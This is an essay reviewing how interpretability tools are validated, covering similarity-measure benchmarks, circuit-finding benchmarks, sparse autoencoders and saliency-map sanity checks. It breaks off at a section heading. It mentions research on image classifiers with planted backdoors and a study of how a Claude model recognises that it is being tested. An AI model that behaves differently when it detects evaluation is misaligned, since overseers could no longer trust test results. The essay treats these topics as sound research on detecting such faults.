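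Whoever builds a benchmark also decides which version of a measure to enter. Ding and colleagues say they put PWCCA in their main table because it performs far better than two plainer summaries of CCA. Their appendix doesn't support this. Averaged over layers and then over the six language tasks, the plain mean correlation scores 0.542 against 0.544 for PWCCA, and it scores higher on four of the six. Several of the p-values printed beside the plain CCA scores fit a correlation of the opposite sign, so those scores need checking before anyone relies on them. If they are right, CCA would no longer win on deletion and HANS combined once plain CCA replaced PWCCA.

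Machine learning as a whole has this problem. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 language models by their scores on different subsets of the eight language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible four-task subsets produced six different top models and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Dehghani and colleagues also note that averaging favours all-rounders, because a model that fails at one task is unlikely to average well even if it is the best at another. Procrustes beat CKA in this way. Favouring all-rounders makes sense for someone who doesn't know which differences between networks will matter, but much less sense for someone who wants to detect one particular kind.

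They worry most about fields without settled benchmarks, where researchers can pick tasks on which their own method does well. They call this rigging the lottery. Research on similarity measures was such a field for a long time. Klabunde and colleagues observe that researchers often introduced a new measure together with a new criterion for judging measures, and ignored the earlier criteria.

### Tuning a measure to a test that everyone reuses

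Most measures have settings, such as the kernel in CKA, the number of neighbours in Jaccard similarity, or the layers to compare. A developer who uses the benchmark score from one setting to decide what to try next is reusing the test adaptively, and the measure gradually becomes fitted to the particular networks in the benchmark. This can be worse than picking the best of a fixed list, because each round builds on chance results from the previous one.

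Combining useless measures can inflate the score more than picking the best one. With the 45 independent pairs, the best of 100 useless measures will score about 0.38. If a developer instead keeps the 50 or so with a positive correlation and averages their distances into one new measure, it will score about 0.65. Each of the 50 agrees slightly, by luck, with these particular accuracy gaps, and averaging preserves that agreement while largely cancelling out the rest of the variation. The combined measure would score about zero on ten new networks. No honest developer sets out to do this, but repeatedly keeping whatever raises the score is a slow version of the same procedure.

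The history of image classification suggests that the danger is smaller than the theory allows. Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They split the change in a classifier's error between the old and new test sets into three parts. The adaptivity gap is how much lower the error is on the old test images than on the whole population they came from, and tuning to the old images widens it. The distribution gap appears if the new images come from a harder population. Sampling error arises because the new test set has a limited number of images.

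Accuracy on the new tests fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. Later classifiers lost less than earlier ones, the opposite of what tuning to the old tests should have caused, since their designers had more chances to adapt to those tests. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the order of the classifiers hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the 31st from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both kept their rank. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

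*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives model similarity as a reason why so much test set reuse did so little harm. If a new model makes mostly the same mistakes as the old ones, evaluating it reveals little new information about the test set. The paper also cites Blum and Hardt's argument that overfitting is easier to limit when analysts only check whether a model beats the previous best and ignore the ones that don't.

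These findings are compatible with the benchmark lottery. Model rankings changed far less when Recht and colleagues used new images for the same task than when Dehghani and colleagues tested the same models on different tasks.

The good news may not fully carry over to similarity measures. With 10,000 test images, as in the new ImageNet set, a classifier's accuracy is uncertain by at most about one percentage point, and the accuracies that Recht and colleagues compared ranged over tens of points. In ReSi's accuracy test, the noise in a score is about as large as the differences between measures. A ranking that is mostly noise won't replicate, whether or not anyone has tuned to it. On the other hand, the benchmarks for similarity measures are young, and few developers have had time to tune against them.

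### A recent measure on both benchmarks

Khandait and Gerken's May 2026 paper is a good test of these concerns because it evaluates new measures on both ReSi and the 2021 challenge sets. It also reports nearly all the results needed to check its claims.

The method borrows from diffusion geometry, which describes the shape of a dataset by how a random walk moves through it. For each layer, it takes the table $S$ of similarities between $n$ inputs, centres it, and converts it into a table of probabilities:

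$$P(S) = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha\, HSH$$

The matrix $H$ does the centring, and $\alpha$ is chosen so that no entry is negative. Every row then sums to 1, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ can serve as the probability of stepping from input $i$ to input $j$. The product of several layers' tables describes a walk that takes one step in each layer. With two layers, the walk tends to lead from $i$ to $j$ when some third input is close to $i$ in one layer and to $j$ in the other. AD-CKA is the CKA similarity between two networks' products. A simpler "multi-scale" version lets the walk take more than one step in a single layer.

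AD-CKA needs a list of layers, and the list varies with the architecture and the test. For BERT, the paper uses layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in the accuracy test but only the last two in the output test. For SmolLM2, a newer language model, it uses layers 17, 21 and 24 for accuracy and the last four for output. The paper reports that layers spread across the whole network work best for accuracy, although the three it uses for SmolLM2 are all in the last third. It doesn't mention a separate set of networks for choosing layers. Its claim about which layers work best suggests that the researchers compared several selections on the benchmark itself. If so, the reported scores are partly the result of tuning.

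The benchmark uses the same layers for both language datasets, SST-2 and MNLI, so the results on one can be roughly checked against the other. The main results table covers only SST-2, where AD-CKA has the best accuracy score of any measure for both BERT and SmolLM2. The appendix adds MNLI and a third model, ALBERT.

| Accuracy test | AD-CKA, SST-2 | CKA, SST-2 | AD-CKA, MNLI | CKA, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
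| BERT | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| ALBERT | 0.14 | 0.66 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Over the two combinations in the main table, AD-CKA averages 0.51 and plain CKA 0.21. Over all six, AD-CKA averages 0.14 and plain CKA 0.28. AD-CKA also has the lower six-way average on the output test, at 0.18 compared with 0.34. The reversal could come from tuning, luck, or a real difference between the datasets, and the scores alone can't show which. Whatever the cause, the scores don't support the paper's suggestion that the pattern reflects a genuine property of language Transformers.

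The image results have a similar gap between the main table and the appendix. In the main table, one of the new measures has the highest accuracy score for each of the four classifiers, though the lead over plain CKA is only 0.02 for the two residual networks. The appendix adds three classifiers, ResNet-34 and two vision Transformers, for which the best new measures score 0.09, −0.23 and 0.03, well behind the best old ones.

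The comparisons may also be uneven. In ReSi, the older measures use only the last hidden layer, while AD-CKA uses two to seven layers on the language and image tests. Khandait and Gerken consider this fair because it tests whether combining layers helps. But it can't show whether the random walk helps, since any method of combining layers might do as well. The comparisons omit an obvious alternative, the average CKA distance over the same layers.

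The comparison on the 2021 challenge sets is cleaner in one respect. AD-CKA uses all eight layers of each BERT medium network there, so nobody had to choose them. But the scores beside it are averages of eight single-layer correlations, which keep the noise of each layer. Averaging the distances first would cancel some of it. Suppose each layer's distances correlate with the accuracy gaps at $r$ and with the distances of every other layer at $q$. Averaging the distances over $k$ layers before computing the correlation gives approximately

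$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,q}}$$

If we assume $q = 0.5$ with eight layers, plain CKA would rise from 0.227 to 0.30 on Antonymy and from 0.122 to 0.16 on Numerical, compared with 0.41 and 0.20 for AD-CKA. The simple average would then account for nearly half of the apparent gain in each case, and with a smaller $q$ it could account for all of it. Anyone could settle this using the activations that Ding and colleagues released.

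Some of the reprinted ReSi scores may not be comparable with the new ones. On the shortcut test for BERT, none of the 24 original measures scores above 0.64. The seven measures that Khandait and Gerken computed themselves all score at least 0.96, including CKA with a different kernel and the multi-scale version of distance correlation. The multi-scale result is especially odd because two thirds of that score is ordinary distance correlation, which scores 0.39. Different networks or inputs in the new runs would explain the jump more easily than seven simultaneous improvements, but the paper doesn't discuss the jump.

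None of this shows that combining layers is a bad idea. The Antonymy score is still the highest reported, and the authors say that their measures don't do well everywhere. But the case for AD-CKA as a better general-purpose measure is weak, and it looks stronger in the paper's main table than in the appendix.

### Making a benchmark score harder to fool

The most direct protection against tuning is a held-out test. A developer could choose the layers for AD-CKA on SST-2, fix them, and report only the MNLI scores. The split has to separate whole networks or datasets, because splitting only the pairs would leave the same networks, with the same chance quirks, on both sides. Splitting by network is hard in ReSi, which has ten networks per test, because two groups of five would give only ten pairs each.

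Training more networks is the better answer, and it is easier to do well than collecting new images for ImageNet, because new networks trained by the same recipe with new seeds come from exactly the same population as the old ones. Any consistent drop in a measure's score on the new networks would therefore be due to tuning or lucky selection. Recht and colleagues found it extremely hard to collect new images that matched the old ones, so they had to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Training small models also takes little compute. Ding and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train their 100 ResNet-14s, so a benchmark's maintainers could keep a fresh batch private and use it only to check published claims.

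Before they see any scores, researchers can also write down their settings, including the layers, preprocessing, correlation coefficient and averaging method. A fixed rule such as "use every layer" is easier to trust than a list of layers that changes with each architecture. If a new measure's settings need tuning, researchers should tune the older measures just as carefully. Klabunde and colleagues say they didn't explore parameter choices for the measures in ReSi, so a carefully tuned new measure has an unfair advantage over them.

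No statistical method can settle which tasks to include, but full result tables let readers choose their own. Every recalculation above required published scores for each task and layer. A paper could also report how often each measure ranks first across all possible selections of tasks, as in the count of 48, 12 and 3 for the 2021 language tests. More simply, a researcher with a particular use in mind can ignore the average and look up the scores on tasks that resemble their own.

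## What else can an interpretability tool be validated against?

Researchers can compare the number a similarity measure returns with gaps in performance. Other interpretability tools produce claims that researchers can't check using accuracy alone. For example, one tool might identify three attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between words) as the source of an answer, and another might identify a direction in a layer as the model's representation of harmful requests. Such claims need other standards, and a tool can do well by one standard but badly by another.

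*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their actual work with the tool, such as doctors diagnosing patients. A human-grounded evaluation gives volunteers a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the tool by a formal proxy, such as how few features an explanation needs.

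Application-grounded evaluations give the most direct evidence but are expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. ReSi and the 2021 tests of similarity measures are functionally grounded, and neither includes an experiment showing that people work better with a high-scoring measure.

This scheme does not specify what should count as the right answer. Researchers have proposed several standards for tools meant to reveal what happens inside a model.

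| Standard | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | The tool recovers an algorithm that someone built into the model | Such models may differ from ordinary ones |
| Behaviour under intervention | Changing the part the tool picked out changes the output as predicted | The prediction rests on a guess about the model's algorithm |
| Usefulness | The tool beats simpler methods at a task | Success doesn't require a true explanation |
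| Scientific standards | The tool's claims could fail, hold up when repeated, and predict new behaviour | Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a pass |

Researchers can also plant a fault or a hidden behaviour in a model and check whether a tool exposes it.

### Models with a known algorithm

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task in a network. Several methods search for circuits automatically, but nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore built 86 small Transformers with known circuits. They based 85 of these on Tracr, which compiles an algorithm directly into a Transformer's weights. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, unlike those in a trained one, so the researchers trained new networks to follow the same algorithms.

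The training relies on interchange interventions. The researchers run the network on one input, replace a component's activations with those from a second input, and look at the output. Training rewards three things:

1. Without any replacement, the network gives the right output.
2. When they replace the activations of a component in the circuit, the output changes exactly as it would if they made the same replacement in the algorithm.
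3. When they replace the activations of a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement. Without it, a network trained to compute $3x + 2$ could meet the other two while components outside the intended circuit still influenced its output. The 16 main networks met the second and third requirements on 100% of validation examples.

The team then tested five circuit-finding methods on these 16 networks. The score is the probability that a method rates a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, using circuits researchers had found by hand, hadn't shown which was better. ACDC was not significantly different from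 edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of each connection instead of measuring it. The team concluded that the two are equally good, but with only 16 networks, a non-significant difference doesn't show that.

ACDC may also have won partly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and suggest that the small gradients are one reason two of the gradient-based methods did badly. This weakens their claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, in which any method that can't find the circuit won't give faithful results on large models either, because a gradient-based method could fail on these networks and still work on ordinary ones. Each network also runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things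 at once.

### Ordinary models under intervention

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In one task, the model has to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

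To score a circuit $C$, they keep its activations and replace everything else with activations from a counterfactual input, a changed version of the sentence. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the full network and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Since a larger circuit is usually more faithful, the benchmark has each method produce circuits of many sizes and averages how far they fall from 1:

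$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the network's connections. Lower values are better.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the same name task, so the two standards can be compared directly.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
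| EAP, counterfactual replacement | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of replacing each connection in turn, ranks first on GPT-2 but last on the known circuit, where it does worse than random. Across the ten methods with both scores, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.03, which rises to 0.35 without exact edge patching. This is weak evidence, because there is only one network with a known circuit, and exact edge patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a method that does well on one test will do well on the other.

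The two EAP rows suggest one cause of the disagreement. The two versions differ only in what replaces the original activations. MIB's scoring uses counterfactual replacement, so Mueller and colleagues expected methods that also use it to have an advantage. The counterfactual version is about ten times closer to the full model on GPT-2 than the version that uses average activations, but slightly behind it on the known circuit. Much of its lead on GPT-2 may therefore come from using the same kind of replacement as the scoring.

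MIB has a second score, CPR, which is the average of $f$, so higher is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team raised the best GPT-2 score on the name task from 2.30 to 2.43 by averaging the results of four methods. An average above 1 means that the circuits tend to favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against it. CPR is useful for finding the components that help, but a circuit that outperforms the model describes the model's behavior poorly, so Mueller and colleagues keep the two scores separate. They also reserve a private test set with names absent from the public data, which makes it harder to tune to the benchmark.

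### Does the model carry the one?

MIB's other track tests claims about what a set of features represents. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, and that two features in one layer store whether to carry the one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If the researcher is right, copying the values of those two features from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

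The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns features by maximising this same score on training examples. For the carry in Llama 3.1, DAS scored 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 99% in the best layer for the feature that represents the answer itself.

A score of 65% could mean that DAS missed the carry or that Llama adds in some other way. DAS searched specifically for features that would pass, and found them for the science questions, so I think the result counts partly against the schoolbook hypothesis, though the test can't settle it. MIB also drops examples that the model gets wrong, so even a high score can't show why the model makes mistakes.

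*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can separate attributes that tend to go together, such as a city's country, continent and language. Changing the features for one attribute should leave the other attributes unchanged. In tests on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a form of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best here too.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split a layer's activations into features that each stand for one concept. It approximates every activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

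$$h \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j$$

The dictionary has more directions $d_j$ than there are neurons, but training pushes all but a few of the weights $z_j$ to zero for any given input, so its features are rarely active.

Whether these features are useful depends on how they compare with something simpler. MIB compares them with the neurons themselves, using the same procedure to select the relevant features and neurons. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over layers.

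| What the features should represent | Model | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 82 | 70 |
| Answer to a science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 74 |
| Position of the answer | Gemma 2 2B | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 55 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 32 |
| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 38 |

The SAE features are never ahead, and on the science questions they are 9 to 14 points behind.

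Other studies from 2025 reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on ordinary activations across 113 datasets, and found little advantage for the SAEs. AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a given concept, found that prompting the model worked better than using SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based ones.

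The choice of baseline explains some of the conflict with earlier, more positive results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the studies of Gemma models with results favourable to SAEs compared the SAEs with classifiers that read only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that combines activations from the whole text, the apparent advantage shrank for SAEs that also did this. The survey warns against attributing all the disagreement to the baseline, because the studies also differ in other ways.

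SAEBench, also from 2025, is a benchmark for SAEs. It measures how accurately they reconstruct activations and how well they perform on tasks such as classifying text from a few features and removing gender bias from a classifier. A better score may not carry over to other data. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new kind of SAE that beats the available baselines on SAEBench's classification tasks, in both layers and at both sparsity levels tested, but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

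Researchers have taken good scores on reconstruction, interpretability, classification and editing as evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a model's real features. If these scores are good evidence, a properly trained SAE should score much better than one whose key parts keep random values. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one such partly random SAE explained as much of the variation in the activations as a standard trained SAE, and only 6% less than a fully trained SAE of the same design. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model uses.

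Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right features. If they are right, some of the failures came from how researchers picked features rather than from the features themselves.

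A tool that loses to a probe can still be useful. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and could suggest a concept nobody had considered. Ding and colleagues made a similar point when they argued against replacing similarity measures with differences in performance. The fair test is therefore whether SAEs lead people to discoveries they would otherwise miss, which a classification benchmark doesn't measure.

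Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose measuring an explanation's value to people by how much more often they predict a model's behavior correctly with it. If they are right 60% of the time without help and 75% with an SAE's explanation, the explanation adds 15 percentage points. But if reading a few more of the model's answers also brings them to 75%, the SAE has added nothing over a method that takes much less work. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's common failings.

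### Claims that can fail, repeat and predict

Researchers can also judge a tool by the quality of the claims they make with it, as in any science. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements for these claims. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or change the data slightly. It must also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to say in advance how the model will behave in new conditions.

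They illustrate this with machine translation. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor". Suppose a model picks the masculine *el doctor* whenever a certain neuron is active, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is choosing gender by profession, or it might represent men, in which case the model doesn't have this bias. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, and repeating the analysis on similar data won't rule out either one. Testing the model on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor could distinguish them, because they predict different results.

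Lee and colleagues cite a study of a similar case in a real SAE, where a feature represented refusing a request in chat conversations but not in ordinary web text.

They rate four families of methods against the three requirements. One of these families is concept bottleneck models, which make predictions using concepts that human experts specify.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
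|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three. These ratings are judgements, though, and the paper gives no rule for telling a "maybe" from a "yes". Reproducibility also isn't enough, since a probe can reliably find information that the network never uses.

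Barez and colleagues make some of these requirements measurable. Let $M$ be the model's performance on some behaviour. For a set of components $S$, they define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give opposite results for the same claim. Imagine a model with two attention heads, either of which can produce a behaviour alone. Removing one head has no effect, so its necessity is 0. Keeping only that head preserves the behaviour, so its sufficiency is 1. Whether the claim "this head produces the behaviour" is true depends on which of the two the researcher meant, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the numbers can always report a success. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so this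 is a practical problem. Stating the claim and the test beforehand would solve it.

### Is usefulness enough?

Much of the disagreement over these standards stems from disagreement about what interpretability is for. One side values a tool for what it lets people do. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, without discouraging exploratory work.

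Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a measurable task connected to a safety goal, and using complicated methods only if simple ones such as prompting and probing fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this approach with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there studied how a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, and steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

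Others argue that understanding can be real before anyone has a use for it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution before they had the theories. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples from machine learning, including the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. That discovery later led to better designs for another kind of language model.

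These examples show that understanding sometimes proves useful later. But they are selected successes, so they don't show how often it never does. They also became convincing once they had produced a measurable improvement, so they support being patient about when to test a finding, but are weaker evidence about whether to test it at all.

A better argument against relying on usefulness is that a method can score well on a task by taking shortcuts. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises measuring progress by a chosen downstream metric. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is more sympathetic to the pragmatic approach, but warns that the approach can turn into claiming success on easy proxies. Model stitching is a clear example. Balogh and Jelasity found that a stitching layer trained for accuracy can score well without showing that two representations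 are alike.

I think the most fundamental reason for caution comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue that people need explanations mainly when they can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. If a complete test existed, people could run it and skip the explanation. So any task score used to validate a tool leaves out some of the situations in which people need the tool most.

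But understanding alone isn't a usable standard. Barez and colleagues write that researchers in the field often pick favourable examples and reward explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful. Without an outside check, a researcher can't easily tell whether they have understood a network or only feel that they have.

I think the test should depend on the claim, because passing a test for one kind of claim doesn't establish another. If an engineer claims only that a probe catches harmful requests, it is enough for the probe to beat other detectors on realistic requests, whether or not it reveals how the model works. A researcher who says that a model adds by carrying the one is making a claim about mechanism, and should offer a prediction that would fail if the claim were false.

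### Predicting which answers will survive a change

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a contest that combines parts of both approaches. They argue that RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB are too controlled to reveal much about the strongest models. Their contest uses olympiad-level mathematics problems and top-performing models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems.

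Contestants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. For one geometry problem, the organisers replaced the side lengths of a triangle with variables and wrote a short program that computes the correct answer for any suitable values. They can then generate as many new versions as they need and test the model on them. A model that uses a general method should solve the new versions, but one that relies on a shortcut may fail.

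An interpretability tool can be tested on how well it predicts a model's later behaviour, which can be checked without knowing the model's true algorithm. The test also resembles the real decision of choosing between models that score equally well on a benchmark. On a sample of problems, a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the outcome with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

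The rules let contestants use token probabilities and other statistics that can be computed without examining the model's internals. An entry might therefore win just by detecting when the model's predictions are uncertain. To show that interpretability contributed something, an entry would have to beat the best method that uses only such statistics.

The final test set is also small. It has 30 problems and at least eight models, or about 240 predictions. If these were independent, an accuracy of 70% would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. They aren't, because some problems will be fragile for nearly every model. In the extreme case where all eight models have the same outcome on each problem, the uncertainty grows to about 16 points, more than the gap between the two baselines. The organisers plan to calculate confidence intervals by resampling individual test examples,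 but resampling whole problems would give more accurate intervals. The organisers expect to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026.

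## Can planted faults show what explanations of image classifiers miss?

An interpretability tool is most valuable when it reveals a fault that accuracy tests miss. To test for this, researchers can train networks with known faults and see whether the tool's output changes. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this a counter-audit. Denain and Steinhardt kept the standard of sensitivity and specificity from the 2021 similarity paper they co-wrote. By this standard, the tool's output should differ more between a faulty network and a normal one than among normal ones.

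Most of the tools in these experiments produce heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a classifier's answer.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) planted about the largest fault possible by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should then change a great deal.

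Some methods passed. The plain gradient, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score for a class, changed as expected. So did Grad-CAM, which highlights larger regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because it stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed.

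Adebayo and colleagues judge explanation methods by their invariances, much as others judge similarity measures. Every method is insensitive to some changes to the network, and if one of those changes matters for a task, the method is unsuitable for that task. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, doesn't use the network at all, but its output looks strikingly like some heatmaps. Looking plausible is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap explains anything.

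The test result can depend on how one compares the heatmaps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the image. After randomisation, its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once.

The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed. In a picture of one object on a plain background, a heatmap has little to highlight besides the object, so similar heatmaps from a trained and a random network are weaker evidence of a defect.

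### More realistic bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues moved on to mistakes an engineer might really make. They planted bugs in the training data, the weights, and the inputs given to a finished network.

One data bug was planted by pasting birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests in the training images. The resulting classifier labeled empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the background, as they should have.

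In another test, they flipped 10% of the training labels. For every method, the heatmaps for a mislabelled image were similar to those from a network trained with the right label. They concluded that heatmaps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled examples. But the faulty network's training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network could have reached it by learning only about a third of them. Both networks would then give the same answer for the remaining mislabelled images, so similar heatmaps would be correct.

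The team also asked 54 people to rate how ready dog-breed classifiers were for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Some participants still recommended the faulty network, so a heatmap can show a fault without leading its user to act on it. Participants rejected networks with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong.

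### Twelve normal networks and 24 faulty ones

Denain and Steinhardt tested a wider range of faults. They compared 24 faulty ResNet-50 image classifiers with a reference group of 12 ResNet-50s, which were trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different seeds.

Ten of the 24 networks have "stark" anomalies, most of which noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary images. Three were trained on noisy images, six on images altered to fool the network (adversarial training), and one on images with repainted textures.

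The other 14 have "subtle" anomalies, which mainly affect particular images. Six of these networks have backdoors, so adding a trigger to any image produces an answer chosen in advance. Four learned from a spurious cue, the class number, which was printed in the corner of 10% to 100% of their training images. Three were trained without images from one class, and one was trained with people's faces blurred.

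The study covers four heatmap methods (Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM) and Caricatures, which are computer-generated pictures that exaggerate whatever a chosen layer responds to in the original image.

The anomaly score measures how unusual a network's explanation is. Let $z$ be the suspect network's explanation of an image, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the normal networks' explanations of the same image, and $d$ a distance between pictures. Then

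$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The numerator is the suspect's average distance from the normal networks, and the denominator is the normal networks' average distance from each other. The study uses LPIPS for $d$, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in another trained network. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

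Suppose the distances between the heatmaps of three normal networks are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, which average 0.20. If a suspect network's distances from those three are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, they average 0.30, so its score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. A second suspect with an average distance of 0.206 scores 1.03.

A method detects a faulty network if the network's score, averaged over 50 test images, is higher than every normal network's score. In the example, the three normal networks score 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 when each is compared with the other two, so the method detects the first suspect but misses the second. With 12 normal networks, a thirteenth normal one would have the highest score by chance about 1 time in 13.

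The false alarm rate could be somewhat higher because the published formula, applied literally to a normal network, includes that network's zero distance from itself. This lowers the average score of the 12 normal networks to about 0.92, while a new normal network would still average 1. However, the results show little sign of a problem, since the five methods made no detections in 20 attempts on the networks with a missing class or blurred faces.

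### What the five methods detected

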